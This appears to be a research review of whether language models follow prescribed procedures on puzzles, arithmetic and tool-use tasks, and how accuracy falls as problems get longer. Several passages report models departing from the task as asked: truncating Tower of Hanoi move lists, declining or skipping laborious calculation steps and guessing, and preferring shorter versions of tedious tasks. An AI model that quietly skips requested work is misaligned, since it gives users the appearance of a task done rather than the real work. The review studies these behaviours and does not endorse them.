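In Blocksworld, a plan can be evidence of whether the model followed the procedure. If B is on A and has to go on C, the universal algorithm takes four moves, because it first puts B on the table. Moving B directly to C takes two. Both plans are correct, but the shorter one departs from the procedure. This check doesn't work on the 261 single-stack problems, because all the blocks started on the table.

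Three further tasks provide indirect evidence. The researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo the last-letter task with up to 20 words, the coin-flipping version of parity, and arithmetic expressions with up to 29 operations.

| Prompt | Coin | Last letters | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 56.4% | 10.0% | 24.1% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 95.7% | 52.5% | 56.1% |
| Worked examples | 98.9% | 51.1% | 50.4% |
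| Incorrect worked examples | 96.8% | 48.2% | not tested |

Accuracy held up well at greater lengths only on the coin problem. With examples involving one to three people, it first fell below 90% at 31 people. But a general instruction to think step by step worked almost as well as the examples, and so did incorrect examples. GPT-4-Turbo evidently had its own way of solving the problem, so its success is weak evidence that it learned the demonstrated method. In the addition experiments, by contrast, errors in every step of the prompt reduced Codex's accuracy to nearly zero.

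On the last-letter task, worked examples also gave no advantage over the general instruction. As the lists grew, accuracy fell to the level of direct answers. The answers still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues take this as a sign that the examples changed the style of the output without teaching a procedure. The errors could also come from mistakes in joining the letters, like those Codex made.

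The arithmetic task was designed to test whether small errors were accumulating. In an expression such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), every intermediate result is a whole number from 1 to 9. Only 118 such single calculations exist, and GPT-4-Turbo got each one right when given it separately. The researchers infer that the model failed on long expressions because it had not learned the procedure.

This inference leaves out part of each step. The model also has to find the innermost brackets, replace them with the result and copy the rest of the expression. In the addition experiments, Codex never made a mistake adding a column, but it often miscopied digits. Perfect scores on the single calculations therefore don't rule out errors in long expressions.

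### Why the results differ

The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Both found that ordinary chain-of-thought examples work poorly on longer problems, including joining last letters, a task both studies tested. Stechly and colleagues did not test least-to-most prompting, so the studies disagree partly about formats that only one of them tried.

The SCAN prompts contain much of the solution already. Their 14 translations were chosen to cover everything a SCAN command can mean, and their 8 breakdowns leave little doubt about how to divide a new command. Splitting the task into separate questions also keeps the model to the procedure, somewhat like the program that stored the instructions in Chain of Computation.

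Grade-school mathematics problems show how much this preparation matters, because there is no standard way to break them down. On the GSM8K collection, least-to-most prompting raised Codex's accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.4%. Accuracy rose more on problems with at least five steps, from 39.1% to 45.2%. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues found that when a person supplied the breakdown, the model could solve almost all the problems it had failed. They also say that examples of breaking down one kind of problem don't usually help with another kind.

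The author's preparation can't be the whole explanation, since the stacking prompt also spelled out its procedure in detail. But the tests differed greatly in how much longer the problems were than the examples. The longest breakdown in the SCAN examples has four parts, and the most complicated commands need six. The action sequences for those commands are much longer than six parts would suggest, because "thrice" can triple a long sequence. In the block-stacking tests, the examples had up to three blocks and the problems up to twenty. When least-to-most prompting had to go from three-word examples to twelve-word problems, its accuracy fell to 74%.

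Each step in block stacking also depends on more text than a step in command translation. To translate "jump around left thrice", Codex takes its answer for "jump around left" and repeats it three times. To find the next block for a stack, a model has to search the goal for the statement that mentions the block it has just placed. With twenty blocks, there are nineteen statements to search. The stacking procedure also starts by checking whether each block belongs at the bottom, which takes longer as the stack grows. Alphabetical stacks mostly avoid the search, which may be why they were easier.

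Another possible cause is the amount of state the model must keep track of. Translating one half of a SCAN command changes nothing in the other half, but moving a block changes which blocks can move next. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) attributes failures in Blocksworld to this and to the difficulty of recovering when one move prevents a later one, but it offers this explanation as background to a training method and does not test it. The explanation applies less well to these prompts because the universal algorithm never leads to a dead end, and when all the blocks start on the table, the model only has to remember how far it has built the stack. Accuracy fell on those problems too. Having to search a longer goal and take more steps are more likely causes there, though no experiment in either paper varied them separately.

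### Reasoning models on Blocksworld

Newer models can solve much larger Blocksworld problems without learning a procedure from the prompt. In early 2025, their success was clearest on small problems. *Cost-Awareness in Tree-Search LLM Planning* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 did well on problems of up to five blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp then tested models on 45 new problems with 5 to 477 blocks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). The prompt gave the rules of Blocksworld in a formal language, a list of common mistakes, and solved examples from two other planning tasks. The models could not use tools.

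Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved 34 of the problems, GPT-5 solved 21 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 19. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 29 within its time limit. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 3. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 31, but GPT-5 solved only 12 and DeepSeek-R1 only 3.

These results do not mean that the models can solve every problem in that range. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that language models produced valid plans for up to 477 blocks and 1,194 steps. In the paper by Corrêa and colleagues, the largest test problem has 477 blocks, and 1,194 steps is the length of the longest plan a conventional planner produced.

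Gemini's written reasoning often used the same procedure as the universal algorithm, which is to put all the blocks on the table and then build the required stacks. The prompt did not contain this procedure, so Gemini's success is evidence of what it had learned in training. It also often recognised Blocksworld despite the random names.

Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Reasoning Gap*, taught the procedure to a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini from 2024. In the prompt, they described the procedure, the rules and some likely mistakes in ordinary language, and listed the moves that solve one small problem, without the reasoning behind them. They compared this with giving no strategy and with giving strategies written by a stronger model, o1. The table shows success on the first attempt, using the best of the strategies o1 wrote.

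| Blocks | Problems | No strategy | Strategy by o1 | Strategy by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 50 | 30% | 56% | 98% |
| 10–12 | 20 | 0% | 5% | 85% |
| 18–19 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The researchers' strategy clearly caused the improvement, because the rest of the prompt was the same. Accuracy still fell as problems got larger, but far more slowly than without the strategy. When o1-mini could retry failed problems up to four times, it solved all of them. The result conflicts with a general claim that language models cannot use a written procedure on large problems, though Borro and colleagues used a different model and described the steps instead of demonstrating them.

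It is less clear whether o1-mini followed the procedure. On the smallest problems, the strategy reduced its average reasoning from 6,754 tokens to 2,435, as expected if it no longer had to search for a method. But token counts and success rates don't show which steps it took. A better test would be to check its plans for blocks moved directly from one stack to another, since the strategy requires putting every block on the table first. Gemini 3.1 Pro often chooses this strategy unprompted, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence that it had learned the procedure from the prompt. Researchers would need to teach such a model a procedure it doesn't already use.

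## Puzzles in which the model is given the solution algorithm

A written strategy helped o1-mini stack blocks, but supplying the algorithm did not help models in a much-discussed experiment on two other puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. For the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, they ran a second test with the solution algorithm in the prompt. The models failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

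### The two puzzles

With three disks, numbered from 1 (the smallest) to 3, the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes seven moves:

| Move | Disk | From and to | Rod A | Rod B | Rod C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3 2 1 | | |
| 1 | 1 | A to C | 3 2 | | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | A to B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | C to B | 3 | 2 1 | |
| 4 | 3 | A to C | | 2 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | B to A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
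| 6 | 2 | B to C | 1 | | 3 2 |
| 7 | 1 | A to C | | | 3 2 1 |

No shorter solution exists, because the largest disk can't move to rod C until all the others are on rod B. For the same reason, the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 4,095 for twelve.

Checker Jumping starts with n red checkers on the left of a row, n blue ones on the right, and one empty square between them. The player has to swap the two colours. A checker can slide forward into the empty square, or jump forward over one checker of the other colour to reach it. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes n² jumps, and the other 2n moves are slides. The total is (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 with four checkers of each colour. Checkers can't move backwards, so one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable, whereas a player can always reverse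 a bad move in the Tower of Hanoi.

### Adding the algorithm to the prompt

The reasoning models in the study were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from it, and OpenAI's o3-mini, all from early 2025. Each model had 25 attempts at every puzzle size. The ordinary prompt contained the rules and the seven-move solution above, but not the method for finding it. A simulator then carried out the model's list of moves and accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, even one longer than necessary.

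With this prompt, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Claude solved nearly all puzzles with five disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of those with eight, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. In Checker Jumping, the models failed with as few as four checkers of each colour.

For the second test, Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode (an informal description of a program) to the same prompt. In shortened form, the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi was:

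```
Solve(n, source, target, auxiliary):
    if n = 1:
        move the top disk from source to target
    otherwise:
        Solve(n-1, source, auxiliary, target)
        move the top disk from source to target
        Solve(n-1, auxiliary, target, source)
```

Giving the model the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi did not improve its accuracy, which collapsed at roughly the same number of disks as without the algorithm. The result for Checker Jumping was similar. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because finding a solution should take much more computation than following a given one. They conclude that reasoning models have trouble both finding a strategy and executing logical steps.

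### What the algorithms left to the model

The prompt gave complete pseudocode but no worked trace. To follow the pseudocode, a model has to keep track of which calls to "Solve" it has started but not finished, and with ten disks, as many as ten can be open at once. Because the prompt contained no example of how to do this, it was closer to the instruction-only prompt, with which Codex did poorly on long sums, than to an algorithmic prompt.

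The prompt also made the algorithm optional, ending with the words "You can use this algorithm as a scratchpad". The simulator checked only whether the moves were legal and reached the goal. Unchanged accuracy therefore can't show whether the models made mistakes in following the pseudocode or didn't use it.

The models may also have already known the algorithm. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) reports preliminary tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. A model that can write the recursive algorithm itself gains little from receiving it in the prompt. This would explain why providing the algorithm made no difference here, although a written strategy helped o1-mini so much in Blocksworld. It does not explain why the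 models, once given the algorithm, failed to carry it out.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that Checker Jumping, whose solution seems less familiar to models, showed the same pattern. But their algorithm for that puzzle is a search. It tries each legal move in turn, continues from there, and goes back when it gets stuck. With two checkers of each colour, its second move already leads to a dead end:

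```
R R _ B B
R _ R B B
_ R R B B
```

No checker can move now, so the search must return to the second line and try something else. A model following this algorithm must still discover which moves work, and may have to write out many failed attempts. The Checker Jumping test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model executes a known solution. The Tower of Hanoi test is better evidence because its algorithm determines every move.

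### Failing earlier with more disks

Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make its first error before move 50 with twelve disks but get past move 100 without an error with ten. They take this as a sign that the model applies its strategy inconsistently.

To move twelve disks from A to C, the recursive algorithm first moves eleven to B, which requires first moving ten to C. The first 1,023 moves for twelve disks are therefore the complete solution for ten, and a model that followed the algorithm would write the same opening moves in both cases. If it makes mistakes sooner with twelve disks, the size of the puzzle must be affecting how it carries out those moves, even though the two extra disks stay where they are throughout them. Anil and colleagues' parity models also made early mistakes on longer strings.

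Some of the difference could be due to chance, since the move at which the first error occurs varies widely between attempts even if every move is equally reliable. The simulator also detects a departure from the algorithm only when it leads to an illegal move. Most positions in the Tower of Hanoi have three legal moves, so a model could stop following the algorithm well before the simulator detects a failure.

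### Output limits, strict scoring and refusals

One explanation for the collapse is that the models reached their token limit. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *BeyondBench* that writing the final list of moves takes about 12 tokens per move. At that rate, the list needs about 3,000 tokens for eight disks, 49,000 for twelve and 98,000 for thirteen. Shojaee and colleagues set a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. They removed puzzles with more than twelve disks from the revised version of their paper.

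Output limits could also have affected the twelve-disk results, because the models' reasoning counts towards the limit. They probably did not cause the failures at eight disks, where the collapse began. Eight-disk solutions usually contained an error by about move 50, and ten-disk solutions by about move 100, long before the end of the list. Models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they were well below the output limit.

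Strict scoring is a more serious objection. A puzzle with eight disks counts as solved only if all 255 moves are legal. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, give the approximate chance of solving a puzzle with n disks as p to the power of 2ⁿ − 1, where p is the per-step accuracy. A model with 99.5% per-step accuracy would solve 73% of puzzles with six disks, 28% with eight and fewer than 1% with ten. The success rate would therefore fall steeply even if the model followed the algorithm and only occasionally slipped, yet the paper treats an abrupt collapse as a sign that a model matches patterns instead of executing an algorithm.

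This objection applies to the result with the supplied algorithm. A model that knows the algorithm can still make a mistake in copying a disk's number or recalling its position, so accuracy could collapse at the same point with or without the algorithm. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also supplied an explicit algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and attributes the collapse to small random errors that accumulate.

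Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that choosing tokens randomly causes the errors. When they had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it failed at eight disks instead of nine, so random choice was not the main cause. But the most probable token can also be wrong, and the test doesn't rule out that such mistakes accumulate.

Some critics say that the models declined to write out hundreds of moves, which Dubach, in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, describes as a strategic refusal. Such a refusal would be a departure from the procedure rather than an error in carrying it out, so it would affect how to interpret the result. However, we found no count of such refusals, and Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses that contained moves in the requested format. That filter should have removed outright refusals, but perhaps not lists that a model had deliberately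 cut short.

### Criticisms of the paper's wider claim

Other criticisms leave the supplied-algorithm result untouched. They concern the paper's broader claim that reasoning models do not develop general problem-solving abilities.

In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The original tests included unsolvable puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat. Shojaee and colleagues removed these from the revised version, noting that models mostly failed with three or more pairs anyway.

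Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with solvable puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more recent Google model. The model had little trouble with three pairs, and it solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three, so difficulty did not simply grow with the number of moves. None of these tests supplied an algorithm.

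Human error is another reason for caution about the wider claim. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM article that welcomes the Apple findings, concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. Lawsen's program-writing test gives some further reason for caution, because a model that can write a correct program clearly understands something about the solution. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models can reason through the steps themselves, not whether they can get the answer with tools.

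### Solving the Tower of Hanoi in stages

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested whether shorter outputs would prevent the collapse. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, giving it the resulting position before each new request. They ran ten trials for each puzzle size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so answer length could not fully explain the collapse.

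In a second version, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves and shared a record of what they had done. This version did worse, and problems began at four disks. The copies usually made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

Su, Marques and colleagues went further in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025) by having a program keep track of the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time by calling a tool. The program blocked illegal moves and showed the models the new position after each call. The models could also see all their earlier moves.

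They still failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. Many attempts got stuck in loops, returning to the same positions and often repeating the same moves from there. Su and colleagues set a limit of 30,000 tokens for the single-response version, and no answer reached it on puzzles with up to eight disks. This is further evidence against output limits as the cause of the failures, although each result comes from a single run.

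The program kept track of the disks, so the loops show that losing track of them was not the only problem. The loops may reflect the difficulty of continuing from the middle. The recursive solution describes how to move a whole stack from the start, so a model that sees only a position halfway through has to work out which part of the solution comes next. Its previous moves help only if they were correct.

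Both studies bear on why accuracy collapsed in the original experiment, but neither gave the models an algorithm, so they can't show whether a model would have kept to one. A direct test would repeat the tool-based version, give the model a rule for choosing the next move from the current position, and count how often its moves matched the rule.

### Optimal strategies and more recent models

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) came closer to this test by giving models the optimal strategy for both puzzles, so they no longer had to search in Checker Jumping. The models also had to write the position after each move, which let the researchers distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in recording its result. The study tested o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking without tools.

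The models were generally most reliable when they made one move per request and saw only the current position. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied this approach to much longer Tower of Hanoi solutions. On larger puzzles, however, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make any number of moves before starting again from the position it had reached.

In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were spread fairly evenly across steps, and with up to twelve disks no step had an error rate above 8%. But in Checker Jumping with twelve or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini made almost no errors on most steps and failed more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with fifteen of each colour. The difficult steps differed between models, so they were probably not inherently the hardest parts of the puzzle.

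The models had the strategy in the prompt but kept making mistakes in the same few positions. Random slips would be more spread out, so the models evidently misapplied the strategy in a consistent way on those steps. Asking several times and taking the most common answer did not help, because that answer was often wrong. Letting o4-mini work several moves ahead and combining the results did help, and it could then solve puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves.

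That is far beyond the 24 moves at which Shojaee and colleagues report a collapse. The difference doesn't show how much the strategy helped, because all of Pushkin and Abbé's prompts contained it, and the models and the way of working also differed between the two studies.

We found no experiment that gave a model released in 2026 the algorithm for either puzzle. Utsho and colleagues tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They report that accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%, but they did not compare prompts with and without an algorithm. The failure at around eight disks is therefore a finding about models from 2025, and current models may have a different limit.

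### Tracing a line in an image

In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) did give newer models a written procedure, though for a visual task. They tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each image showed a spiral line with eight coloured dots on it. The model had to start at one end, follow the line, and list the dots in order.

The researchers made the task harder by winding the spiral more tightly. The length of the line and the number of dots stayed the same, so the procedure had no more steps than before. People's accuracy barely changed, from 100% on the loosest spirals to 98.6% on the tightest. The models did much worse:

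| Model | Loosest spirals | Tightest spirals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

In a common error, the model jumped from one turn of the spiral to the next and continued from there.

Hong and colleagues then compared the ordinary prompt with one containing a human-written tracing procedure. A third prompt contained a general procedure that the model itself had described after seeing an example. Neither procedure improved accuracy substantially or prevented the drop on tighter spirals.

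The models' own descriptions were much like the human one: start at the marked end, follow the visible line, and stay on it. They could evidently state the procedure, just as the models in Lawsen's test could write a program for the Tower of Hanoi. On tight spirals, however, they tried to reconstruct the spiral from the dots' coordinates or distances from the centre instead of going from dot to dot, even when the prompt included the procedure.

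The models may have changed methods because they could not reliably detect where the line went. In a separate experiment, the researchers examined the internal calculations of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as it traced a line among others. Its representation of the current dot always contained that dot's colour, but information about the next dot on the line weakened as the researchers added nearby lines, and tracing accuracy fell from 100% to 28%. A clearer description of a step can't supply information the model lacks. The Tower of Hanoi is different because each move is easy and the difficulty lies in making hundreds of them.

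Extended reasoning helped most models only a little, but it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 percentage points. The model's reasoning grew from an average of 501 tokens on the loosest spirals to 3,443 on the tightest, partly because it moved away from the tracing procedure, dividing the spiral into rings and working out how they connected.

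## How often models leave the prescribed steps

GPT-5.4 stopped tracing the line on tight spirals. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* reports that some models cut their lists of Tower of Hanoi moves short, with explanations such as "to avoid making this too long". These examples show that models depart from the prescribed steps, but not how often, or whether departures increase with length. To find out, researchers have to compare many outputs with the prescribed steps and separate skipped steps from incorrect ones.

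### Arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps

Panda and colleagues attempted such a count with their arithmetic procedures, in which every step computes a new value from earlier ones. In words, one of the procedures works like this for the inputs 8 and 7:

| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the two inputs | 15 |
| 2 | Take the second input away from the result of step 1 | 8 |
| 3 | Take the second input away from the result of step 2 | 1 |
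| 4 | Do the same calculation as in step 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Add the second input to the result of step 3 | 8 |

The answer is the result of the last step, 8.

The researchers generated 55,000 problems. Some used a single arithmetic operation, such as addition, and others mixed all four. They tested 15 open-weight models, from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to Kimi-K2.5 with 1.1 trillion. The prompt always contained the full procedure, so the models did not have to find a method.

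The main measure was first-answer accuracy, the share of problems on which the first answer in the required format was right. Averaged over the models, it fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. On mixed procedures, accuracy was about 24 percentage points lower when steps could use values from up to seven positions back instead of only one. Models almost never corrected themselves. Counting a correct answer anywhere in the output, instead of only the first answer, raised accuracy by 0.03 points.

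The researchers counted the steps in each output with a program that searched for the word "Step" followed by a number. The table shows the percentage-point change between 5 and 95 steps in the shares of outputs with too few steps, the exact number and too many, and in the share with a readable answer.

| Model | Too few steps | Exact number | Too many steps | Readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
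| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | +53.8 | −54.0 | +0.2 | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +45.8 | −57.0 | +11.2 | −60.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | +38.9 | −1.1 | −37.9 | −39.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +20.5 | −20.5 | 0.0 | −12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +12.9 | −12.9 | 0.0 | −12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | +2.7 | −2.7 | 0.0 | −13.3 |

Outputs with too few steps became more common for all 15 models, by about 25 points on average. The two models at the top of the table seem to have failed in different ways. Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave a readable answer almost as often on long procedures as on short ones, which suggests that it shortened the procedure but still answered. The DeepSeek model often gave no readable answer, so many of its low step counts may come from outputs that never reached the end.

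Across all models, the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 points, while accuracy fell by 43. Missing answers are therefore a large part of the decline, but the share of outputs with a readable but wrong answer must also have risen by about 18 points.

### What a low step count can mean

The paper includes several outputs for the problem with 8 and 7. The last column below shows what a search for "Step" and a number would find in three of them. The correct count is five.

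| Model | Written steps | Answer | Steps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 8 (right) | 0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | All correct, but with the two inputs numbered as steps 1 and 2 | 8 (right) | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | All correct, in a numbered list without the word "Step" | 12 (wrong) | 0 |

The search would count Olmo's output as having too many steps and Mistral's as having too few, although both models did every step correctly. Mistral gave the answer 12 before starting the steps, worked through them to reach 8, and then gave 12 again. Its final answer didn't use the result of the steps, so the error was neither a slip nor a departure within them.

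Panda and colleagues also gave the models conflicting instructions, telling them to show all intermediate steps but to output only the answer in its tags. According to the paper, gpt-oss-120b often gave the answer alone, which follows the second instruction. Its rise of only 2.7 points is therefore poor evidence that it kept to the procedure, because a model's count can't change much if it shows no steps on either short or long procedures. The formatting instructions may also explain one output in which Olmo wrote no steps and answered 42, the number in the prompt's sample answer.

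A model can also reach the right answer with fewer steps. In the example, step 2 subtracts the 7 that step 1 added, step 5 reverses step 3, and nothing uses the result of step 4. A model that detects this can return the first input without calculating anything.

Long addition procedures may have an even simpler shortcut. In the paper's sample prompt, every step combines the latest value with the second input. If the addition procedures have the same form, 95 steps starting from x and y give x + 95y, which takes one multiplication and one addition. The largest reported addition result, 9,560, is consistent with this, since the formula gives at most 9,600 for inputs of at most 100. The prompt prohibited optimising the steps, so a model that used this shortcut would depart from the procedure even though its answer would be right.

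The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Repeated multiplication produced results as large as 10¹⁹⁰, so the later steps in those procedures were much harder than the early ones. Answers had to match only after rounding to three decimal places, but that gives no leeway on numbers that large. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. The reference answers may also contain errors. The program that computed them, as printed in the paper, skips any operation that fails, such as division by zero, and could then return an earlier value as the correct result.

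Panda and colleagues acknowledge that their step count depends on a text pattern. They argue this is unlikely to explain the trend, because low counts became more common as accuracy fell and readable answers became rarer. The argument is reasonable for quirks that stay the same at every length. If Mistral always leaves out the word "Step", that cannot produce a difference between short and long procedures. But a model may change its format on a long procedure, for example by putting several operations on one line, which could also lower the count.

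One caption in the paper attributes the errors on long procedures mainly to incomplete execution rather than wrong arithmetic. The step counts can't establish this, because the search doesn't check the values within the steps and the paper doesn't show that the outputs with too few steps were the ones with wrong answers.

The researchers ran each setting once and tested no commercial frontier models. The results are good evidence that these open models' outputs change as procedures get longer, but the 54-point rise for Qwen3-4B-Thinking does not measure how often it departed from the procedure.

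### Replacing the requested algorithm

*AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by content instead of counting steps. It has over 3,000 problems covering 27 algorithms, and the study tested 25 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Each prompt names the algorithm to use but doesn't spell out its steps, so the models had to know the procedure already. One problem asks how many ways eight students of different heights can stand in three rows if heights must decrease along each row and column. The model may not run code and has to use dynamic programming, a method that solves smaller versions of a problem and stores the results for reuse.

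The researchers have a separate class for errors in which the model doesn't use the requested algorithm. It has four types:

- The model tries every possibility (brute force).
- It derives the answer directly from a formula.
- It guesses.
- It declines to carry out the detailed steps, for example the calculation of a table of running totals.

Mistakes in carrying out the right algorithm, such as wrong arithmetic or mixed-up row numbers, belong to a separate class of error. This is close to the distinction between departures and slips.

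Sun and colleagues present the frequencies only in charts, without exact numbers. They divided each problem into three difficulty levels but don't report errors by level, so the study doesn't show whether models replace the algorithm more often on harder problems. Accuracy did vary by type of algorithm, but that doesn't show how models do on longer problems for the same algorithm. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, for instance, got 92% on a group that includes recursion and simple searches, and 49% on a group consisting mostly of dynamic programming.

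The classification probably misses many departures because the researchers labelled only wrong answers, so the charts exclude correct answers reached by brute force. The labels also depend on o3, which assigned them after another model divided each answer into sections. The classes overlap, since calculating the answer directly from a formula also appears among the errors in designing an algorithm.

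Sun and colleagues report that, on dynamic programming problems, models relatively often set up a correct solution and then abandoned it to look for a better one. They call this strategic over-exploration and classify it as an execution error. In their example, a model defines the table it needs, fills in the first entries, and then writes "Wait, maybe there is a better solution" and starts again.

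They suspect that reinforcement learning contributes to it by encouraging models to vary their choice of tokens, but filling in a table requires long runs of numbers and brackets that leave little choice. As evidence, they show that such predictable tokens often occur within ten tokens of words like "wait" and "but". This is weak evidence of cause, because a model working on a table writes numbers and brackets almost everywhere.

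### Counting tool calls

Departures are easier to count when each step is an action that a computer records. In *Beyond State Machines*, Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues (2026) tested models on procedures for managing mobile phone networks. The models carried out each step by calling a tool, so the researchers could compare the logged calls with the prescribed steps.

The main test of procedure length used 100 tools, each of which returned one measurement for a region, such as average data speed. The model had to call between 5 and 50 of them in the order the instructions listed, then summarise the results and point out anything abnormal. The researchers ran each procedure length 30 times with three Qwen models and sorted the failures into five types: calling a wrong tool, repeating a call, stopping early, calling the tools in the wrong order, and making no calls.

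As the procedures got longer, the models failed mostly by stopping early. The models with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters did much worse by 20 steps, and the larger one declined faster. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is better at using tools, was almost perfect up to 30 steps but failed much more often at 50. All three models were highly reliable on a different procedure with only three steps.

This is clearer evidence of departures than Panda and colleagues' counts. The models had no arithmetic to do, so a calculation error can't explain a run that stopped early. The log also doesn't depend on how a model formats its text. Garigipati and colleagues count a run as stopped early only if every call up to that point was correct and in order.

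But their task may have made early stopping unusually likely, because the measurements did not depend on one another and a model could write a plausible summary of the network after 20 of them. In long addition, a model that stops after half the columns doesn't have an answer. The five types also don't clearly cover a run that skips one tool in the middle and then continues to the end.

Written traces can come close to this precision if the procedure allows only one correct entry at each step. *LongProc* (2025) has six such tasks, with detailed instructions and worked examples, and a program can compare a model's output with the correct one entry by entry. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) examined failed attempts to work out what a program does without running it, and marked the line of code at which each trace first went wrong. It separately recorded faults such as steps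 that do not exist in the program. Either method would have handled the outputs from Olmo and Mistral correctly.

### Skipping the laborious steps

Models sometimes follow most of a procedure but leave out the part that takes the most work. *SoS1* (2025) asked models to decide whether a polynomial can be written as a sum of squared terms, and gave them steps to follow in the prompt. Step 5 required heavy matrix calculations, and models often skipped it and guessed from the results of the earlier steps, especially when the polynomial was long and complicated. On simpler polynomials, o1-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview also tended to skip it, while DeepSeek-V3 worked through all the steps. The paper doesn't report how frequently models skipped the step.

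*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on tasks that can be made more tedious without making any step harder, such as counting words in longer and longer paragraphs. Models sometimes simplified the problem or made an educated guess instead of doing the computation, most often on logic puzzles, where they looked for quick ways to rule out options. These shortcuts worked only on small puzzles.

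More capable models may be more inclined to avoid tedious work. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), researchers offered 20 models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models usually preferred the shorter version more strongly when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and the difference was larger in more capable models. This is only indirect evidence about whether models skip prescribed steps, because they were choosing a task in advance, not dropping a step partway through one.

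Departures can also be sensible. The arithmetic problems in *SenseMath* (2026) have shortcuts, much as 999 × 7 is easier to compute as 7,000 − 7. When asked to work step by step, models used a shortcut in 20% to 39% of their answers on four-digit problems, depending on the model, and in 37% to 59% on 16-digit problems. The prompt didn't prescribe particular steps, so these weren't departures from a taught procedure, but they suggest that models replace routine calculation more often as it gets longer. Because long calculations are more error-prone, a model that switches to a shortcut may get more answers right than one that keeps to the steps.

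On other tasks, leaving out the steps coincided with failure. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) had older models work out the results of short programs. Most errors were in outputs that gave the final result without a trace of the program's execution. The missing trace may have caused those errors, or the models may have been more likely to omit it on programs they couldn't follow.

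### Missing steps and wrong steps

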